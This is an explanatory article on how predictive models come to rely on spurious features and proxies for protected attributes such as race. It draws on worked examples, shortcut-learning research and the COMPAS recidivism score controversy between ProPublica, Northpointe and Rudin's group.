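# Spurious features and protected attributes in model predictions, and whether explanations reveal their use

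## What does it mean for a model to use a feature it should not?

A predictive model is a rule, usually fitted by computer to past cases, that uses recorded facts about a new case to guess something not yet observed. Courts, lenders, hospitals and websites use such models to estimate who will be arrested again, who will repay a loan, which scans show disease and which reviews are fake. Because the fitting procedure picks up whatever helps predict the outcome, a model can come to depend on facts that people consider irrelevant to the question, or that law and ethics rule out as grounds for a decision. Much research examines whether explanations (numbers, highlighted words, written reasons) let people see when this has happened.

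*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) uses a public dataset of defendants from Broward County, Florida, that gives each person's sex, age, current charge and number of earlier adult and juvenile offences. One record might describe a 24-year-old man charged with theft who has three adult offences and no juvenile ones. Each of these entries is a feature, or input to a model. The label is the outcome to predict, here whether police arrested the person again within two years, as they did in 48% of one set of 1,000 cases. The training data are past cases with known labels, which *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) writes as pairs (x, y) of feature lists and labels. A learning algorithm uses these pairs to find a function m, the model, which gives the prediction ŷ = m(x) for a new defendant.

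The same scheme fits hotel reviews, where the features are words and short runs of words instead of court records, and the label is "genuine" or "invented". Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, took 400 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from TripAdvisor and paid online workers to invent 400 more. The paper prints one of each, both about the same hotel. The genuine review calls it "The James" and praises the service and the location. The invented one begins "My husband and I stayed at the James Chicago Hotel for our anniversary" and names the city twice more. A model fitted to such texts can end up treating the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review is invented, even though a genuine review of a Chicago hotel may well name the city.

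Rearrest is an imperfect label for reoffending, since police do not catch everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, add that police arrest Black and white people who commit the same minor offence at different rates, a problem they call label bias. So a model could match its labels perfectly and still overstate how often one group reoffends.

### Unreliable features and impermissible ones

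Someone who objects to the word "Chicago" and someone who objects to race are making different complaints.

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but has no stable or meaningful link to what the model ought to predict. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that detects knee arthritis from a hospital's tag in the X-ray image. If the tag happens to correlate with arthritis in the training images, the model scores well on similar images but fails at a hospital with different tags or none. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the word "shortcut" only when a model bases its decision on such a correlation. This distinction is useful because a dataset can contain a spurious feature that a given model ignores.

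Statisticians use "spurious" more strictly, for any correlation that is not causal, but machine learning researchers mostly don't. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviews 287 papers on the subject and finds 12 that relied on causality. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that the correlation does not hold on new data. Others were that it is irrelevant to the task (104), harmful (80) or unlike human reasoning (53), and some papers made several of these complaints. The looser usage is reasonable because a non-causal correlation can be dependable. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one predicts the other although neither causes the other. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious depends on who is judging it. That seems a little strong for the arthritis model,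 because whether the tag still predicts arthritis at the next hospital is an empirical question, even if somebody has to choose which hospitals count.

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic that law or ethics restricts as a basis for decisions. Stanford's course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* lists race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability for the United States, and notes that the exact list depends on the statute. It also depends on the setting. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives age as a prohibited basis in lending, while tools that predict reoffending routinely use it.

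A protected attribute can fit that definition and still predict well. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* tabulates 7,214 defendants from the Florida data, and its counts give a two-year recidivism rate of 55% among African American defendants against 41% among everyone else, and 51% among men against 38% among women. These are raw rates, and the label depends partly on policing, so they show only that race and sex carry information about the label. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, argues that race and sex often do help to predict who will repay a loan or reoffend, and that the law restricts their use whether or not that use is rational. Courts, by contrast, sometimes justify the ban on using race and sex by calling them irrelevant.

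The two complaints therefore need different evidence. Testing the model on data from another city and counting its errors can show whether a feature is spurious, but new data cannot settle whether a court may hold a person's race against them.

A feature can be spurious, protected, or both. The hospital tag is spurious but is not a protected characteristic. Bell and Wang give gender in CelebA as an example of both. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which 95% of the blond people are women. Models trained on it to recognise hair colour tend to infer gender and use that, although gender is not part of what makes hair blond.

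Leaving a protected attribute out of a model can hurt the group the law meant to protect. Sex, for example, is protected but not spurious in predicting violent crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that women typically go on to commit fewer violent crimes than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk and can lead to harsher treatment of them. For this reason, Wisconsin and other jurisdictions use separate tools for men and women.

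Lin and colleagues count the number of earlier offences among the strong predictors of rearrest, and it is neither protected nor, apparently, spurious. But arrest records reflect where police patrol as well as what people do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. If police watch one group more closely, the number of past arrests is also partly an indicator of group membership.

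### Proxies

A permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute is a proxy. Hellman's examples are a postcode, which is evidence of race in a segregated city, and a degree from Wellesley, a women's college. Several harmless-looking features can also act as a proxy in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) mentions that browsing history can reveal gender. Deleting the race column, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, therefore accomplishes less than it seems to. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, still calls this policy the dominant paradigm.

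*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), following Tschantz, distinguishes proxy capacity, which is how well a feature lets one recover the protected attribute, from proxy use, which is whether the model uses the feature at all. Correlation across the population can understate capacity. A Wellesley degree correlates only weakly with sex because most women never went there, yet almost everyone who has one is a woman. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, therefore looks for the value or range of a feature that best reveals group membership, and calls the feature a proxy if the group's share among people with that value or in that range reaches a threshold T.

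A fixed threshold would treat groups unequally. For a group that makes up half the population, a 95% share requires evidence of 19 to 1 in favour of membership; for a group that makes up 3%, it requires about 614 to 1. Sharma instead fixes the strength of evidence, B, and derives the threshold from the group's share of the population, π:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Scholars disagree about whether a feature's capacity to stand in for a protected attribute is enough to make it a proxy, and Hellman sets out the rival accounts. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz count a feature as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because it correlates with the protected attribute. Their account covers an insurer's model that uses membership of a Facebook support group for a genetic disease, but not a lender's use of postcodes, which also predict repayment through wealth and income. Accounts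 that require a history of discrimination behind the correlation cover postcodes but probably miss the Facebook group. Under US constitutional law, the test is intention. Tschantz gives an example that is difficult for any purely statistical account. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but it would be odd to call it racial discrimination when a doctor uses the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia.

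The broad definition, which counts any feature informative about a protected attribute as a proxy, is the practical one for studying what a model computes. It includes the sickle-cell test, so finding a proxy in this sense does not by itself show that anyone did wrong.

### Three meanings of "the model uses race"

In a hypothetical town, there are ten defendants, five from racial group A and five from group B. Four As and one B live in the north of the town, and one A and four Bs live in the south. We can compare three rules for flagging people as high risk.

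The postcode rule flags everyone in the north, and its form doesn't record race. The court-date rule flags anyone who has missed a court date, which one A and one B have done. Its form records race, but the model gives race a weight of zero. The arrest rule's form also records race, and the rule uses it. It flags As with three or more past arrests and Bs with two or more, perhaps because its designers think that police stop As more readily. This rule flags two people in each group. One of the unflagged As has exactly two arrests, and the rule would flag that person if a clerk changed the group on the form to B.

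| Rule | Race is an input | Changing race alone changes the output | Flagged in group A | Flagged in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | No | No | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Court date | Yes | No | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Arrests | Yes | Yes, for some people | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

A person who reads the form will conclude that the postcode rule does not use race and suspect that the other two do, while a person who compares the flags by group will suspect only the postcode rule.

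The middle question in the table concerns direct reliance, which is whether the output changes when the feature changes and every other input stays fixed. A model m relies directly on race if m(x, r) ≠ m(x, r′) for at least one list of other features x and one pair of races r and r′. Corbett-Davies and Goel call the absence of any such case anti-classification. Tschantz notes that a model can receive an input without using it, so the presence of race among the inputs does not establish direct reliance. Someone has to run the model or examine its internals to find out.

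Indirect reliance is what the postcode rule illustrates: the model reaches a similar result through proxies, without the protected attribute as an input. Here it matters whether one observes race or alters it. Half of the ten defendants get a flag, and on learning that a particular defendant is an A, one should raise the estimate to 80%. Editing the race on that person's file would change nothing. (Had the person grown up as a member of the other group, the address might well have been different too, but that is a question about the town and its history, and no experiment on the model can answer it.)

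American law makes a related distinction between disparate treatment, which means basing a decision on the protected attribute, and disparate impact, where a neutral-looking process produces unequal results. Using a proxy for the attribute does not fit clearly into either category. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, COMPAS, a commercial score that many US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, does not take race as an input, so any reliance on race would have to be indirect.

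### False positives and demographic parity

Two measures are very common in comparisons of groups, and the same ten people can illustrate both. Suppose that the court uses the postcode rule, and that three As reoffend, all in the north, and one B reoffends, in the south.

The false positive rate is the share of people the model flagged among those who did not reoffend. The rule flagged one of the two As who did not reoffend (50%) and one of the four Bs who did not (25%). Dividing by the number of people flagged, which is an easy mistake, gives the share of flags that were wrong. Here that reverses the comparison, because one of the four flags on As was wrong (25%) and so was the only flag on a B (100%). For hotel reviews, the false positive rate is the share of genuine reviews that the model marks as fake.

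Demographic parity means equal rates of favourable decisions across groups. Here the favourable decision is not being flagged, which happens to 20% of As and 80% of Bs. People often report the ratio of the two rates, which is 0.25 here and would be 1 at parity. Lenders run a similar check on loan approvals, called the adverse impact ratio.

The measures can give conflicting results. A perfect forecaster would flag only the four people who reoffend, so the false positive rate would be zero in both groups. The parity ratio would still be only 0.5, because two of the five As and four of the five Bs would go unflagged. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out more generally that when the distribution of risk differs between groups, even accurate models will produce different error rates. A model can also satisfy parity while relying directly on race. The arrest rule, for example, has a parity ratio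 of exactly 1 but treats people with identical records differently by race.

Neither measure identifies which feature produced a gap. A feature attribution is an explanation meant to show which features produced a model's prediction, by giving each one a number for its contribution. For example, a judge might read that three past arrests raised a defendant's score by some amount and that age lowered it. Most attributions are post hoc, meaning that a separate method computes them for an already trained model. Their faithfulness is how closely they reflect what the model computes.

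## How do models come to rely on such features?

Most predictive models come out of a search for the function that makes the smallest mistakes, on average, over the training data. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, state the rule, which the field calls empirical risk minimisation. Choose the function h that minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

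where n is the number of training cases, xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and label of case i, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. Nothing in the formula refers to why a feature predicts the label, so any feature that lowers the average loss gets weight in the model.

### A worked example

Suppose that half of the training cases have a positive label, and that each case has two yes-or-no features. The core feature, which has a stable link to the outcome, agrees with the label 80% of the time. The spurious feature agrees with it 90% of the time. Among cases with the same label, the two are independent. The best way to combine independent pieces of evidence is to add up their log-odds, so each feature's weight is the natural logarithm of the odds that it is right:

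core: ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

spurious: ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20

The model adds a feature's weight to the score for a "yes" and subtracts it for a "no", then predicts a positive label if the total is above zero. When the features disagree, the spurious one determines the prediction because its weight is 2.20 and the core feature's is only 1.39. The prediction therefore always matches the spurious feature. The core feature affects only the model's confidence, which is 97% when the two agree and 69% when they don't.

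| Model | Accuracy on the training data | Accuracy once the spurious link vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both features, weighted as above | 90% | 50% |
| Core feature alone | 80% | 80% |

A developer who tests these two models on new cases from the same source will measure 90% accuracy for one and 80% for the other, and will keep the more accurate one, which later fails. That is the right choice for minimizing average error, because the two features give different predictions in 26 cases out of 100 and the spurious one is right in 18 of them.

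The damage this does depends on what other features the model can use. If the model also has a second core feature that is right 80% of the time, again independent of the others, the two core weights sum to 2.77, which is enough to outweigh the spurious feature when both oppose it. The model is then about 93% accurate in training and still 80% accurate after the spurious link vanishes.

Average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors fall. The original two-feature model scores 90% overall and 0% on the cases where the spurious feature points the wrong way. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group when the test cases are split, typically by label and spurious feature. With ordinary training, Gourabathina and colleagues got 95.0% average accuracy on hair colour in the CelebA photographs but 57.6% in the worst group. The worst group in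 CelebA is usually blond men, who are rare. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the figures were 88.6% and 41.7%. On a registry of heart patients they were 95.1% and 93.3%, so a large gap is not inevitable. Small groups are especially at risk because the average loss weights each group by its share of the population, so a model can do badly on a rare group without raising its average loss much.

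### Where the correlations come from

Some correlations arise from how people gathered the data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects the classic image cases of the 2010s. Most photographs of cows show grass, and networks trained on them failed to recognise a cow on a beach. Like the arthritis model described earlier, a pneumonia detector learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for example from a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the model could make a reasonable guess at the diagnosis from the hospital alone. A model can use a similar shortcut whenever a dataset is assembled from separate sources, such as genuine and commissioned hotel reviews.

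Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate such a shortcut with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could classify them by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller, and nothing in the pictures indicated which rule was intended. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

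Biased labels can also lead a model to rely on a protected attribute. Suppose that 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police catch half of the reoffenders in group A but only a quarter of those in group B. The recorded rearrest rates are then 20% and 10%. A model that has group membership or a good proxy for it among its inputs lowers its average error by scoring people in group A twice as high as people in group B, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe this problem as label bias. It is harder to notice than a spurious feature because it need not lower accuracy on new data. If police in the next city work the same way, the test labels there contain the same error and the model will look accurate. Collecting more such records would give more precise estimates of the rearrest rates but would not remove the bias.

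A model can come to rely on a protected attribute even when its labels are correct, because past treatment can make groups differ in the outcome itself. For example, a lender may have accurate repayment records in a city where banks long refused credit to one racial group, whose members have smaller savings as a result. If the lender records savings, race may add little to the prediction. If it doesn't, race and postcode both help predict repayment in place of savings, and a model trained to minimise error gives weight to whichever is available. Collecting a better feature might fix this problem, but it would not correct biased arrest labels.

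### Why deleting race does not remove its influence

The obvious response is to delete the protected attribute before training. A short derivation shows what happens next. Let y be the outcome, x a permitted feature and a the protected attribute, and suppose that

y = bx + ca + error

a = dx + noise

The second equation says only that x and a go together in the data, not that x causes a. Substituting it into the first gives

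y = (b + cd)x + (c × noise + error)

If the noise and the error are uncorrelated with x, regressing y on x alone gives x the coefficient b + cd. The extra term, cd, is omitted-variable bias, which comes from the part of the protected attribute's contribution that x can linearly predict.

In the hypothetical town from the previous section, four of the five people in the north belong to group A, as does one of the five in the south, so the chance of being an A is d = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 higher in the north. Suppose address has no bearing on rearrest (b = 0) but the recorded rearrest rate is 30 percentage points higher for As than for Bs (c = 0.3). A model with both features gives address no weight, but when refitted without the race column, it gives address a coefficient of 0 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. It then scores everyone in the north 18 percentage points higher than everyone in the south, only because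 a larger share of people in the north are As.

Deletion reduces the average gap between the groups from 30 points to 0.6 × 18, or about 11, because 80% of As and 20% of Bs live in the north. The one B in the north now gets a higher score than before, and the one A in the south gets a lower one. In a linear model, the share of the gap that remains equals the share of the variation in group membership that the permitted features explain, which here is 36%. Real datasets have many more columns, and if together they predict race almost perfectly, almost all of the 30-point gap remains.

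Deleting race rules out direct reliance on it but not indirect reliance. Deletion prevents both only if c is zero, meaning race adds nothing once the other features are known, or if d is zero, meaning no permitted feature correlates with race.

An alternative is to keep race in the data while fitting the model, then enter the same value of a for everyone when scoring. The permitted feature then keeps its own coefficient, b, and the gap in the town disappears. But this requires recording race, which defeats the purpose of a policy of not looking at it. The method also doesn't help when b itself reflects biased policing, as it might if x were the number of past arrests.

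### The preference for simple features

In the cases so far, models relied on the spurious feature because it predicted better. Neural networks can also rely more on a feature that predicts worse if it is easier to learn, which researchers call simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images that stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. Every 0 was paired with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks trained on these images used only the digit. Shuffling the photographs among the images left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to learn from the photographs alone.

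In a second, more surprising experiment, the researchers combined a simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy with several complicated ones that each predicted the label perfectly. (They measured complexity by the number of straight pieces that a boundary between the classes needs.) The networks scored about 95% on test data and ignored the complicated features, although the same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was missing. Minimising average error cannot explain this, since the complicated features would have produced fewer errors, so the cause has to lie in how the training procedure searches. The datasets were artificial and had an unusually sharp contrast between easy and hard features, so the result shows how strong the bias towards simple features can get but not its usual strength.

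Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when the simple feature wins. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a candidate model p is

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training cases, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per case that the model's imperfect predictions cost. With little data the first term dominates and simple models win. With more data the second term takes over. If a robust model is more complex than a spurious one but predicts better, it becomes the cheaper of the two once

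N > (L_robust − L_spurious) / (D_spurious − D_robust)

If the robust model takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves a tenth of a bit per case, the switch to it should come at 10,000 cases.

The researchers tested this on the task of classifying handwritten digits as above or below five, with colour as an easy but unreliable cue. Across their configurations, the predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with the dataset sizes at which real networks changed the feature they mainly relied on, although the networks changed gradually.

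More data does not always help, though. In a second set-up, the images also contained small watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did but took many examples to learn. As the data increased, reliance on the digit rose, peaked, and then fell as the networks learned to use the watermarks. The problem is worse in the worked example above if its spurious feature is both simpler and more predictive than the core feature. In that case the crossover never happens, and no amount of data from the same source will fix the model.

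### Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones

Developers now usually make a language or image model for a task by fine-tuning. They take a model already trained on a very large and varied collection of text or images, and continue training it on a smaller set of examples of the task. The earlier training, called pretraining, may help. Marty and colleagues suggest that it supplies in advance part of the information needed to describe complex features, so a fine-tuned model can learn to use them from less data.

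Fine-tuning can make a model rely on a spurious feature even when it could already do the task without it, at least in an extreme case. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned chat models to classify film reviews after adding a fixed marker to every negative review in the training set. On test reviews where the marker appeared equally often with both labels, accuracy fell from about 88% before fine-tuning to about 51% after it. The models had learned to use the marker instead of the words of the review, which they could already classify well. The paper presents a marker that always predicts the label as an artificial case.

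Weaker correlations have weaker effects, and measuring accuracy may not reveal them. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) describes language models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions in which option C was correct 75% of the time. Their accuracy on validation questions fell only slightly, but when they made a mistake, they chose C about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the original model.

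Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3 models of three sizes with three training methods, on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a spurious pattern, such as an irrelevant date in the correct answer. Raising the share from 10% to 90% often reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when the contaminated examples taught the model to reply "no answer" to questions about a document, but it stayed level or rose on some arithmetic tasks. No training method was the most robust in every case.

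How much of the model the developer retrains may matter too. *Belief-Sim* (2026) uses language models to predict how susceptible different demographic groups are to misinformation. In its tests, removing the shortcut almost never changed the predictions of models in which only the final layer was retrained. When the whole model was retrained, the share of predictions that changed was usually small as well, but it reached 11% for one model on one dataset.

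Fine-tuning can also tie a task to an unrelated trait. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts, and its answers on unrelated political topics also moved to the right. Their explanation, which also applies to the cows and the grass, is that whoever selects the examples determines both the task and the incidental trait, and the training signal does not separate the two.

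Researchers still disagree about where such reliance ends up inside the model. Two research teams split the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights into components and ranked them by size. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues find the unwanted trait in the largest component. Sun and Troitskii find that discarding the smaller components reduces reliance on shortcuts by between 23% and 68% on four ordinary datasets, and lowers accuracy by less than two points. The results may be compatible. A trait that runs through every training example could well leave a larger trace than a cue that is right only some of the time, and the teams also used different fine-tuning methods. But a repair designed for one situation could easily miss the problem in the other.

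Larger models are not consistently less reliant on spurious features. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match images with text, without fine-tuning them, so its results describe the models developers start from. Larger models tended to be better at general image recognition (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean identical rankings) and, less strongly, to have higher worst-group accuracy on hair colour in CelebA (0.48). On a harder test, where both the background and a nearby object could mislead the model about the type of car, the correlation with size was 0.05.

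The training data mattered more. Its size still correlated at 0.41 with worst-group accuracy on the car test. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on that test, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the difference to the filtering alone. That conclusion is a bit hasty, because the models in the two averages also differed in other ways.

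Models from the first half of 2025 relied on spurious features. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) assembled 124 kinds of misleading image, such as a person holding an umbrella in sunshine, which can lead a model to answer that it is raining. All 15 models they tested, including GPT-4o and o3, scored below the 40.7% that random guessing would give on the original images. These scores exaggerate the problem, because the researchers picked the images from GPT-4o's own mistakes, and the same models got between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions. Fine-tuning one model on a varied set of misleading images raised its accuracy on kinds of misleading cue it had not seen from 35% to 78%, but its overall performance fell by about 14%.

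These results leave open which of the many correlations in a dataset a particular model will use. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied this in *UNMASK* with BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from the late 2010s, on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They found ten surface patterns that predicted the label in the training data. They edited each pattern out of example sentences while keeping the meaning, and measured whether the model's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, which had more extensive pretraining, relied on six. One of the patterns most strongly correlated with the label, in which the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no", affected neither model's predictions.

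RoBERTa also did much better than BERT on a test designed so that models relying on word overlap do badly, with about 74% against 52%. But on toxic comment detection, where mentions of identity groups correlate with the toxic label, its worst-group accuracy was slightly lower than BERT's, at 56% against 59%. Better pretraining helped with word overlap but not with the correlation that involved protected attributes. One possible reason is that the pretraining text contains the same association between identity groups and toxicity, in which case more of that text would not be expected to remove it.

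## Does the COMPAS recidivism score depend on race?

Only the company that sells COMPAS and the agencies that buy it could change an input and see whether the score changes, as researchers can with BERT by editing a sentence and running the model again. Outsiders have therefore argued about whether COMPAS relies on race by analysing past scores, mostly from a single county in Florida.

### How COMPAS works and who can see inside it

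COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Most people booked into jail in Broward County answer a questionnaire, and the software combines their answers with their criminal records to produce several scores from 1 to 10. The main one estimates the risk of a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A separate score covers violent crime.

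ProPublica's 2016 article *Machine Bias* counts 137 questions in the COMPAS questionnaire, including whether either of the defendant's parents ever went to jail or prison. Race is not one of the questions. *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 statement from the developer, equivant (formerly Northpointe), says that the risk scores use six inputs and that most of the questions are used to assess a person's needs, not risk.

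Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the formula that the company's documentation gives for the violence score:

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The company keeps the weights, w₁ to w₅, secret. The last three terms are subscales built from 26 answers in total, and the company does not publish how it combines those answers either. When the company counts six inputs, it presumably counts each subscale as one.

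Northpointe says that every agency using COMPAS can see all the variables and the scoring process. Defendants cannot see them, which can make mistakes hard to contest. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He later found the mistake but could not get the decision changed, because he had no way to show that the error had affected his score.

The best-known legal challenge is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis objected that the trial court had considered a COMPAS score in sentencing him although he could not examine how the company calculated it. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge, reasoning that the score is only advisory and judges may discount it. But it required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to include a written warning that mentions the company's use of trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs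 the factors.

*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) discusses an objection to this reasoning from Brandon Garrett, who pointed out that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. For example, if a defendant has just joined a drug treatment programme, a judge who doesn't know how many points the defendant got for age or past crimes has little basis for deciding how far the programme should lower the estimate.

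### What ProPublica found in Broward County

ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to court and jail records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. For the 7,214 people with two full years of records, it gives these results for the two largest groups (the first row follows from its counts):

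| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Scored medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Scored low, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those who scored medium or high | 63% | 59% |

The second row shows the false positive rate, which became the most famous finding. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had a medium or high score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants.

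A gap like this could arise because the groups differ in age or criminal record. ProPublica therefore fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 of the defendants. The regression uses race, sex, age, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person later reoffended to predict whether they got a medium or high score. Being Black added 0.477 to the log-odds of a higher score. From this, ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get one, and said the test "isolated the effect of race".

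The 45% figure applies to one kind of defendant, a man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. The regression estimates a 17.9% chance of a higher score if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black but otherwise identical, which is 45% more. For men under 25 with five prior offences, the chances are 75.5% if they are white and 83.3% if they are Black, which is only 10% more.

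This finding describes how scores vary with race among people with similar values on the features ProPublica had. It would show what COMPAS computes only if the regression included everything COMPAS uses, in the right form.

### How a regression can find race in a score that ignores it

Suppose that a score depends on age alone. It is 9 at age 20 and 3 at ages 30 and 40. Half of the people in group A are 20 and half are 40, while everyone in group B is 30. An analyst who doesn't know the formula fits a regression with a straight-line term for age and a term for group membership, and gets

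score = 12 − 0.3 × age + 3 × (1 if in group A, 0 if in group B)

The average age is 30 in both groups, so a straight line in age cannot explain why the average score is 6 in group A and 3 in group B. The regression therefore attributes the difference to the group term.

| Person | True score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, age 20 | 9 | 9 |
| Group A, age 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Group B, age 30 | 3 | 3 |
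| Group B, age 20 (not in the data) | 9 | 6 |
| Group A, age 30 (not in the data) | 3 | 6 |

The regression reproduces every score in the data, so checking its accuracy there would not reveal the problem. It is wrong only for kinds of people missing from the data. Changing someone's group on the form and recalculating the real score would show that group membership does not affect it.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that ProPublica's regression approximated COMPAS but did not reveal how it works. A model built to imitate a secret one can match its outputs while using different features, and race can substitute for age and criminal history because it correlates with both in the Broward data.

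Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to recover how COMPAS actually uses age. They reasoned that at any given age, the lowest possible score should belong to people with no criminal history whose current arrest was their first. If the published formula is right, these lowest scores should fall linearly with age, but they follow a curve. On the raw scale that the company converts to scores from 1 to 10, the lowest general score falls by about 0.056 per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 per year up to 50, and by 0.021 per year after that.

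The three researchers conclude that ProPublica's regression is invalid because it assumed a linear effect of age. But the regression in ProPublica's published table uses three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) instead of a linear term. In the invented example, those bands would have given the correct coefficient of zero for group, because the 30-year-olds and the 40-year-olds fall in the same band and have the same score.

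A weaker form of the objection still holds, because the bands treat everyone from 25 to 45 as the same age. The median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. On the reconstructed curve, a 27-year-old scores about a third of a raw point higher than a 33-year-old with the same record. ProPublica's coefficient for race therefore probably includes some of the effect of age, though nobody has shown how much.

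Rudin and her colleagues also tested for race more directly. They subtracted the age curve from each person's score and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race among the features. Adding race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.572 to 0.562 raw points for a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 for the best model. They hypothesise that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most after accounting for age and criminal history.

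That is reasonable, but such a small improvement in accuracy can hide a difference that would matter to a defendant. If half of the defendants are Black and race is unrelated to the other features, adding race lowers the mean squared error by a quarter of the squared gap between the groups. The linear model's mean squared error fell by 0.0113, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.2 raw points. That is as much as the curve gives a young defendant for being nearly four years younger. (This is only a rough calculation, since race does correlate with the other features.)

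A gap of that size still would not show that COMPAS uses race, because the researchers had none of the 22 answers about work, education and drug use that go into the general score. If Black and white defendants with similar records answered those questions differently, race would help predict the score as a proxy for the missing answers. The score would then depend on race indirectly, and measuring how much would require the answers and the score's weights.

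In a reply to this work that Rudin and colleagues quote, Northpointe said they had mistaken an informal description for a technical one. It said the guide was for practitioners and that variable transformations were beyond its scope. Northpointe thereby more or less conceded that the model uses age in some transformed way. The defence is weak because the guide prints an equation, which a judge or reporter would read just as the researchers did. By 2020 the company was trying to publish the model under a patent.

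### Northpointe's reply to ProPublica

Northpointe answered the original article in July 2016. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* summarises the complaints, which include misspecified regression models and a misuse of error rates that led to a false conclusion of racial bias. The company's standard was predictive parity, meaning that people with the same prediction reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. COMPAS comes fairly close to this, with rates of 63% and 59% in the last row of ProPublica's table.

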